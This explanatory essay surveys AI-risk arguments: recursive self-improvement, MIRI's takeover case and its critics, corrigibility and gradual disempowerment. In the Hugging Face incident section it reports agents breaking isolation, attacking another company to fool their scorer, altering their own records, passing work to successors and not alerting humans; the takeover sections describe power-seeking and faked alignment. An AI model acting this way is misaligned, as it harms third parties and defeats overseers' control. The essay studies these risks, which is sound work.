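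His warning about extending trends applies in either case. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely because no flattening is visible so far, but no flattening was visible in world population in 1960 either, and its growth later slowed.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois, published a forecast called *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

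In ordinary exponential growth, a population N grows at the rate dN/dt = aN, where a is constant. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues made it rise instead. People can communicate and cooperate, they reasoned, so a larger population can protect itself better from nature and improve its living conditions. They set a = a₀N^(1/k), which leads to

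N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is "doomsday", when the denominator reaches zero. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of it.

Because k is almost exactly 1, the population on this curve doubles each time half the remaining period passes. The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, then doubling times of 34, 17 and 8 years. The doubling times shrink toward zero as a fixed date approaches, as they do in the AI model when r = 2.

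The paper is partly a joke, but its criticism of both sides in the population debate is serious. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the optimists were right that technology would keep up with the number of mouths to feed, so people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a corrective loop, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant by bringing families down to a little over two children. The means under discussion included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families.

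The formula did well for a long time. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway between the forecast and the date, the population was ahead of the curve. But growth had begun to slow in the 1960s, as the essayist Scott Alexander recounts in *1960* (2019). The total stayed close to the curve for decades after the process behind it had changed. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate. In early October 2026, five weeks before the forecast doomsday, it gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, roughly two hundred times the real one.

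The loop had two links. More people produced better technology, and better technology allowed more people to live. Technology kept improving, so the first link held, but the second broke because people used their growing wealth differently from their ancestors. As more children survived, more women went to school and contraception became widely available, couples chose to have smaller families. The world did not run out of food, and no global mechanism to regulate population was necessary.

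That particular break would not stop an AI loop, because the loop does not depend on AI systems wanting offspring. Alexander suggests that AI might revive the old acceleration by turning money into researchers. A company with more revenue can rent more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher, while a country that wants more human researchers must wait for children to be born and grow up.

Other links could fail instead, such as the supply of chips, the pace of experiments or people's willingness to continue. The population forecast is a warning because it fit the data so well. Von Foerster and colleagues had two thousand years of data on a loop that was already running. Researchers have perhaps two years of data on AI that contributes substantially to AI research, and can infer even less from it about which link will fail, or when.

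A loop can also change the world a great deal before it breaks. Thorstad says that the acceleration will ultimately have a relatively modest effect on total population, and cites a projection of around 11 billion people in 2100. That is modest compared with unlimited growth, but it would be about seven times the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that helps to improve itself to one that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate three conditions. AI research is automatable when AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, without human help and at the same cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that the growth rate of AI capability would keep rising even if the number of human researchers and the supply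 of chips stayed the same. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time, a much stricter meaning than usual. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, and the acceleration could in principle begin before automation is complete.

Their test for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

r × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

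Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it has tripled each year. Research inputs have roughly tripled each year too, so they put r at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. With r = 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points at least double effective research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

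The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clearly measurable benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, although the gain per point seems to be rising.

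This conclusion is fragile because the available numbers are too uncertain to put the loop firmly on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If it is right and the other numbers stay the same, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is less than 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would make r smaller and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

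The productivity estimates are the weakest of them, because they come from people judging their own work. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, far below the figure from Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Surveys of this kind are poor evidence of either safety or the start of an explosion.

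Counts of output have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure quality or importance. Anthropic says the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code is not necessarily better, and much of it may serve no important idea. Tests of research judgement come closer to what matters. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

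*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a harder test. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question one way may undervalue another approach. Still, the result fits the idea of a bottleneck. If AI makes the engineering nearly effortless but people must still find the promising questions and interpret the answers, research speeds up once, and then its pace depends on how fast people can do the remaining work.

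Public tests cannot settle this question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that such benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Its paper *When AI Builds AI* also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

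Better measurements are possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, which should rise if AI is replacing researchers. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and to test directly how much a better model raises research productivity.

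Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records 8%, that growth in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because a system might be able to do all the work of building its successor and still speed up progress only slightly.

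### Why speed matters

Acceleration alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in narrow capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI might improve enormously in these fields while remaining mediocre at running a company or persuading a parliament. Narrow progress could spill over, for instance if a system discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples. Even then, people might keep control of far more capable systems if safety research sped up as well. Chan and colleagues want to measure, among other things, whether automation helps capability more than safety.

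Acceleration is not necessary either, since people could lose control gradually while AI improves at a steady pace. But acceleration makes a loss of control harder to correct. Suppose that a safeguard takes six months to develop. In the idealised model with r = 2, AI's capability grows about threefold in the first six months and about 21-fold in the next six, so a safeguard designed for the system at the start of the second period may be useless by the end.

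Accelerating growth also turns small leads into large ones. If two companies follow the same path three months apart, the leader's AI might start out about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's. With the same three-month lead, it would be more than 3 times as capable by month 10, about 8 times by month 12, and about 31 times by month 13. These numbers depend on an assumption that would fail at some point, but the gap can widen without infinite growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect the same pattern between countries, where a slight technical advantage could become a vast difference in power.

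## Would misaligned superintelligence take control by default?

A widening lead in capability threatens people only if whoever holds it, human or machine, acts against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would do so. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has spent two decades on the problem. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) brought the argument to a wide audience, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes it more briefly. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

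"By default" means what would happen if developers built a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and nobody stopped them. It does not mean the outcome is inevitable, and MIRI thinks a worldwide halt could prevent it.

### The four premises

The argument starts from the claim that a system's capability and its goals can vary independently. Bostrom named this claim the orthogonality thesis, writing that "intelligence and motivation are in a sense orthogonal", a line that MIRI quotes in its introduction to the field. For example, a chess program's search for winning moves would find losing ones just as well if a programmer reversed its scoring. The thesis means that great intelligence does not guarantee a good goal, not that every goal is equally likely.

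The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence by definition outperforms people in virtually every field, including ethics, so it should reason about right and wrong better than anyone. The usual reply is that knowing what is right does not make an agent care about it. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands what his victims consider fair but cheats them anyway.

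The next premise is that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend. Developers do not write goals into a neural network, but use an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well. MIRI argues that this shapes behaviour during training but does not determine the underlying aims. Its main analogy is natural selection, which favoured people who left more surviving descendants but produced cruder drives, such as a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

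Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give a system the same reasons to act. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) noted that machines have no evolutionary history to give them a lust for power, but that more resources help with nearly any goal. Staying switched on helps too, because a system that is switched off can't pursue its goal. So does resisting changes to that goal, because a system with a new goal would neglect the old one.

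The last premise is that a superintelligence with such goals would win. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and who think ten thousand times as fast as people, so they make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan carefully and use cheap simulations, as the designers of space probes do. The superintelligence need not be hostile to people, any more than builders are to the crabgrass on a construction site.

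### Where the attractor would be

Gaining power makes it easier to gain more. A system that earns money can rent chips, run more copies of itself on them and earn more. If it gains control of the software that monitors it, people are less likely to notice its next step. In the toy model of human influence, this reinforcing feedback would push society below the threshold for recovery.

If developers try to change the goal of a system capable enough to stop them, the system has a reason to prevent or undo the change. Its goal would then return after a disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. This applies to good goals as well as bad ones, so the goal the system has when it first becomes able to resist matters a great deal.

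MIRI also calls the pursuit of resources and control a "default endpoint" of many paths that AI development could take. This claim is about many possible systems, not how one system changes over time. If an AI that wants to prove theorems also wants power, it wants it from the start, because controlling more computers would help it prove theorems. In this looser sense, the "basin" is the set of goals that would lead a capable AI to take over, and critics of instrumental convergence dispute how large that set is.

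### From useful power to catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims and argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis supports a version strong enough for the takeover argument.

1. Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
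3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Many writers state instrumental convergence as goal realisation, the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The takeover argument needs the stronger claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, that agents would be likely to pursue those things to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

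The example works because Thorstad has values that outweigh the money, and MIRI's central claim is that training will not reliably give a machine such values. Catastrophic goal pursuit is also a stronger condition than a catastrophe requires. If one system in a hundred sought total control and could get it, the restraint of the other ninety-nine might not save anyone. But defenders who fall back on this weaker claim have to show how often such systems would arise, and they can't do that just by arguing that power is generally useful.

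Misalignment alone does not imply that a superintelligence would take control. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The takeover argument depends on systems giving far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valuing something else so highly that it outweighs every other concern. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in small ways. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. But these systems were very simple, and he expects such errors to shrink as AI learns from a wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible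 moral reasons.

MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is supposed to measure. Similarly, someone who wants great power can behave well in a board game while others are watching, and those watching would learn little about what that person would do with real power.

Other researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows, roughly, that keeping options open is best under most ways of assigning value to outcomes. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running, and that running lets it settle in any of three other states. Four different values can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a patient agent would keep running.

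Thorstad objects first that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. In their theorem, having power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to save whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, suggests that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. A defender can answer that the system's options are never safe while people can switch it off. This gives the system a reason to limit their control, but that reason may not outweigh everything else it values.

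The theorem's result also depends on how one divides the options into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. With 97 dream states and the same three alternatives outside, a dream state has the highest value in 97% of the arrangements. If counting arrangements is a good guide to behaviour, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there, and developers would have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI. If a clever agent would instead see all the dreams as much the same, the number of states was not a good guide in the original argument either. Defenders of the argument should probably accept that the number of states is a poor guide. They can still argue that an AI with a goal in the outside world, such as curing a disease, cannot achieve it while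 counting sheep, but this relies on an assumption about the AI's goals.

Thorstad's broadest objection is that counting possible values tells us little about which values an agent will actually have. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because his values were not drawn at random. Training does not draw an AI's values at random either.

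This is a serious problem for one of MIRI's arguments. MIRI compares a superintelligence's possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which would lose, but the proportion of losing tickets matters only if something like a lottery selects the goal. The analogy with evolution is better because it concerns what a selection process actually produced. Its weakness is that nobody watched early humans and corrected their appetite for sugar. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but says that both find simple, workable solutions first and build on them. It is still an open empirical question whether the simplest way for a network to score well is to share its developers' aims or only to act as if it did. Thorstad is right that nobody has proved that a superintelligence would pursue its goals to catastrophic ends, but that doesn't settle how probable this is.

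### Weak agents and near misses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether advanced AI would pursue goals single-mindedly enough to be dangerous. A perfect maximiser of some quantity would have a reason to control everything that affects that quantity. But a machine built from a huge number of if-then reflexes could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to do it. Grace calls such machines "weak pseudo-agents". She suspects that customers would often prefer them, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

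MIRI answers that difficult work requires persistence. A project that lasts for months runs into unexpected obstacles, and a system that loses track of its objective each time cannot finish the job. As MIRI expected, AI companies have since moved toward agents that work for days with little supervision. Still, a system can persist at a task without trying to control everything that might affect it. Grace also points out that many goals are short-term. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess does not leave the board to accumulate resources.

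She also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Human values already differ from person to person, so such an error might be no worse than handing the future to a different human. AI learned to generate human faces that almost never lack a nose, and it might learn values comparably well. Grace makes an exception for the case where training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share the values its developers wanted, because its real values could be almost anything.

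Pretence would also undermine testing. MIRI argues that developers must get superintelligence right on the first critical try, because they cannot give it a real opportunity to take over to see what it does. Critics reply that every test differs from real use, and crash tests still teach engineers a lot about cars on the road. But a car does not change its behaviour because it is being tested, whereas a system waiting for a chance to take over would behave well in exactly the situations where it could not succeed.

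### Would it win?

Grace argues that intelligence alone brings little power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. People are powerful mainly because they share discoveries, store them and coordinate. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of his time. Grace therefore does not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any human to outdo a whole society. It would also face people with AI tools of their own, who could refuse it money, legal rights and trust.

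MIRI's nation of scientists partly answers this objection, because it is already a society. Copies of an AI could share everything they learn, and Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing and sharing information. So her argument is much stronger against a single system slightly above human level than against millions of copies far above it. Between these cases, the outcome may depend on practical matters such as who can cut the power to a data centre.

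The answer may also depend on whether AI systems side with one another. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* discusses the hope that systems with different goals could keep each other from defeating humanity. In July 2026, researchers had an unexpected opportunity to study how readily hundreds of AI agents cooperate.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

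In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company for the assessment.

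Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. They soon worked out the answers another way, but inferred from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They then spent much of their joint effort on ways to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and that about 60 were motivated primarily by understanding it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read the agents' transcripts, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

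This is good evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence. The agents entered another company's systems because doing so seemed useful for passing a test, not because OpenAI had given them that goal. Of the 100, 66 also showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login credentials. In Thorstad's terms, this is goal pursuit, but it falls far short of catastrophic goal pursuit, since nothing in the findings suggests that the agents sought control over humanity.

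The incident also weakens the reassurance that Thorstad draws from GPT-4o's answers. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Good moral judgement in a short conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave during a long task.

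There is much less evidence for lasting aims. A leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack revealed no connection to the programs in the test. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from a risky experiment, which is hard to reconcile with a simple drive for self-preservation. Some altered the records of their own actions, but the alterations the investigators found were small tests, and the agents said they meant to deceive the scorer, not people.

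However, the shared project outlasted some of its members. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down. To take over, the group would also need an aim that survived the end of the task and a way to pass it on to later, more capable models. Agents that did much of an AI company's research might be able to pass it on, since they would help train their own successors.

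The incident also doesn't settle whether different AI systems would balance each other. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it, but about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal research model. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. The incident does support Grace's view that sharing knowledge brings power, because the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The group was still easy to stop. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.

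Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. But the behaviour was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents doing things their users did not want, escaping from tests or fabricating results. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

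### The basin of corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, including by changing its values. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed that corrigibility is an attractor with a broad basin. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his reasoning that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distortion in an agent's values would persist or get worse. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself.

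Suppose a model is a little too ready to act without permission, and its developers ask it to help design the next version. If it is broadly corrigible, it points out the fault and helps remove it. The next version acts without permission less often and is better at finding the remaining faults. A corrigible model would therefore help people repair a bad goal, using the same ability that would let the superintelligence in MIRI's argument protect one.

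Christiano claims that a fully corrigible AI would stay corrigible, because it would notice any drift and report it. He also claims that a partly corrigible AI would become more corrigible. The second claim is bolder, and it is more useful because developers are unlikely to achieve perfect corrigibility on the first attempt.

Corrigibility does not guarantee good behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses the complaint that safety researchers would be alarmed whether an AI resisted changes to its values or accepted them, since resisting would make it hard to correct and accepting would make it easy to turn evil. A corrigible AI would serve a tyrant if the tyrant were its overseer, but corrigibility gives overseers who want to fix mistakes the chance to do so.

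*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find problems, work out their causes and design fixes. An incorrigible system has reasons to interfere with this work. A corrigible one leaves people free to do it, but they can still fail. A fault that neither the engineers nor the AI can detect goes uncorrected. The pull towards corrigibility may also fade as the obvious faults disappear, long before the system would remain corrigible in situations unlike any in its training.

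An AI might also be stable in most respects and unstable in one. For example, it might accept every correction except those that would harm a particular person it cared about, and nobody would learn of the exception until someone attempted such a correction. Defenders reply that a basin does not have to withstand every imaginable change, because training probably alters a system in a limited number of ways.

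A space probe shows why the edge of the basin matters. Engineers on Earth can replace a clumsy program with a better one as long as the probe's receiver is on. If they send a program that switches the receiver off, they lose the probe, however small the error was.

The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident counts against this basin, because Christiano's mechanism depends on the AI telling people when something has gone wrong. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did not try to notify humans and very rarely considered it.

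## Gradual disempowerment without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even without the power-seeking AI systems that a takeover requires. Companies, governments and private citizens would hand decisions over to AI, usually with good reasons for each one.

Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without people. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects needs them healthy enough to work and willing to obey. This is easy to overlook because every society has depended on people. AI could end this dependence by doing the same work better or more cheaply.

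Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI. An economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. It could become misaligned even if every AI system in it did what its owner asked.

### Economies, cultures and states

US consumers buy about 70% of national output, and workers receive about 60% of the income from it. Human wants and human work therefore drive most of the economy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

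A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Expectations alone could speed up the change. If a firm expects software to replace its translators in five years, it stops training new translators, and then it needs the software. Workers may see no warning in their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first, while some tasks still require people, and then collapse before automation is complete.

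Ideas and customs can spread through a culture without being good for anyone, but so far they have needed people to pass them on, and this has limited the harm they do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, could grow only by finding converts and have almost died out. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even after the people it harmed had died out.

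A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little damage. It spread partly because language models reproduce it easily.

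States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Dictators depend on people too, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would remove that possibility, and AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they form. Taxes on AI profits could also replace taxes on wages.

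Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call the resulting incentive *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse" of states that rely on oil or minerals for revenue. Such a state can neglect its citizens' education because its revenue does not depend on their work. A government or company that relied on AI for revenue would have the same incentive. Drago and Laine propose averting AI catastrophes, spreading the technology widely and making institutions more democratic.

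*Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, describes many hundreds of books and articles on the resource curse, including a substantial body of work arguing that oil makes a state more likely to be autocratic and to suffer civil conflict. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand the incentive. AI could be a worse curse than oil, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. On the other hand, oil money often goes straight to the government, while AI profits would go first to companies, which might resist the government or come to control it.

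### How the losses feed one another

Suppose an AI company makes large profits by replacing office workers and spends some of the money on lobbying. The government wants growth and already gets much of its revenue from such companies, so it cuts taxes on automation and drops a rule that a person must approve every dismissal. More employers then replace their staff. Those workers lose income, pay less tax and can no longer threaten to strike, so politicians risk less by ignoring them. The company's profits rise, and it can spend more on lobbying.

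People could lose power this way without anyone involved wanting it, and each step has precedents. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would live on its payments, which would give it more leverage over them and leave them with less influence over it.

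The same links could protect people. Voters with secure incomes can demand laws that keep those incomes secure, and can pay for newspapers and campaigns that defend the laws. Kulveit and colleagues say that the links have no built-in tendency to favour human values, but this does not mean that the links tend to undermine those values. They may amplify whichever side is ahead, as in the toy model of human influence, where society recovers above a threshold and declines below it. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of such thresholds as an open research question.

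### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 20%. Their income would double, and the economy would be doing well by the usual measures, but something other than people would control four-fifths of it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

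In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes doubled but food and housing prices rose fivefold, they could afford 60% less of both, though entertainment might still be almost free.

Relative disempowerment is neither permanent nor deadly by itself. It would become absolute only if people also failed to secure food, land and energy with their remaining wealth and votes, and they would have very strong reasons to try.

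### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual damage could also end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If society is pictured as a marble in a bowl, the disruptions make the bowl shallower until a light tap sends the marble over the rim.

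Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in public information, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and insecure household devices have given hackers a way in. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

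Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but since most economies recovered from the pandemic, it gives little reason to expect the collapse to be permanent. The scenario plausibly explains how ordinary harms could combine into a disaster, though the claim that nobody could rebuild afterwards needs a separate argument.

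Her scenario, in which institutions stop working, also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which institutions may work extremely well and no longer need people.

### A model of shared knowledge

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, apply the mathematics of attractors to one part of this process, the production of knowledge. Their model follows human cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M. The degree to which people leave their thinking to AI is u, from 0 to 1. With their formulas for AI-generated content filled in, the rates of change are

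H′ = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

Q′ = cH − dαuM + r₂

M′ = eQ − fβαuM + r₃

The r terms stand for outside help, such as education, data curation and technical innovation, and the other constants are positive. Human ability rises when people think for themselves and falls when they rely on AI. Data quality rises with human ability and falls with AI-generated text. The models improve with good data and get worse when trained on AI output.

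Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. In the first, all three quantities grow. In the second, they settle into a fragile balance. In the third, human capacity and data quality decline while the models settle at a stable level with little diversity. Wu and colleagues claim that the system shifts into decline at a critical level of reliance, where the healthy equilibrium becomes unstable.

The equations as printed have no tipping point. For any fixed u above zero, they are linear and have one resting point, which is stable. Human capacity settles there at (a(1 − u) + r₁)/(bu). If a and b are both 1 and there is no outside help (r₁ = 0), capacity is 9 when u is 0.1, 1 when u is 0.5 and about 0.11 when u is 0.9, with no sudden drop in between. Wu and colleagues place their simulation's threshold at the point where the slope of a smooth curve changes most.

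In the model, heavier reliance on AI leads to a lower stable level, but the harms that produce this result are assumptions. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on people who rely on AI tools or search engines, and on models trained on AI output. The model has no quantity for diversity, so calling the result "low-diversity" is an interpretation. Reliance is a fixed input, so nothing in the model makes people rely on AI more.

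The low state is therefore an attractor for a given level of reliance, but a society that relied on AI less would recover. It might be trapped if u rose as H fell, because people who had lost the ability to do something would have to leave it to AI. Wu and colleagues present the model as a conceptual framework that nobody has yet validated with data. One of its testable predictions is that people's own writing will become less varied as they rely on AI more.

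### Have the first steps happened?

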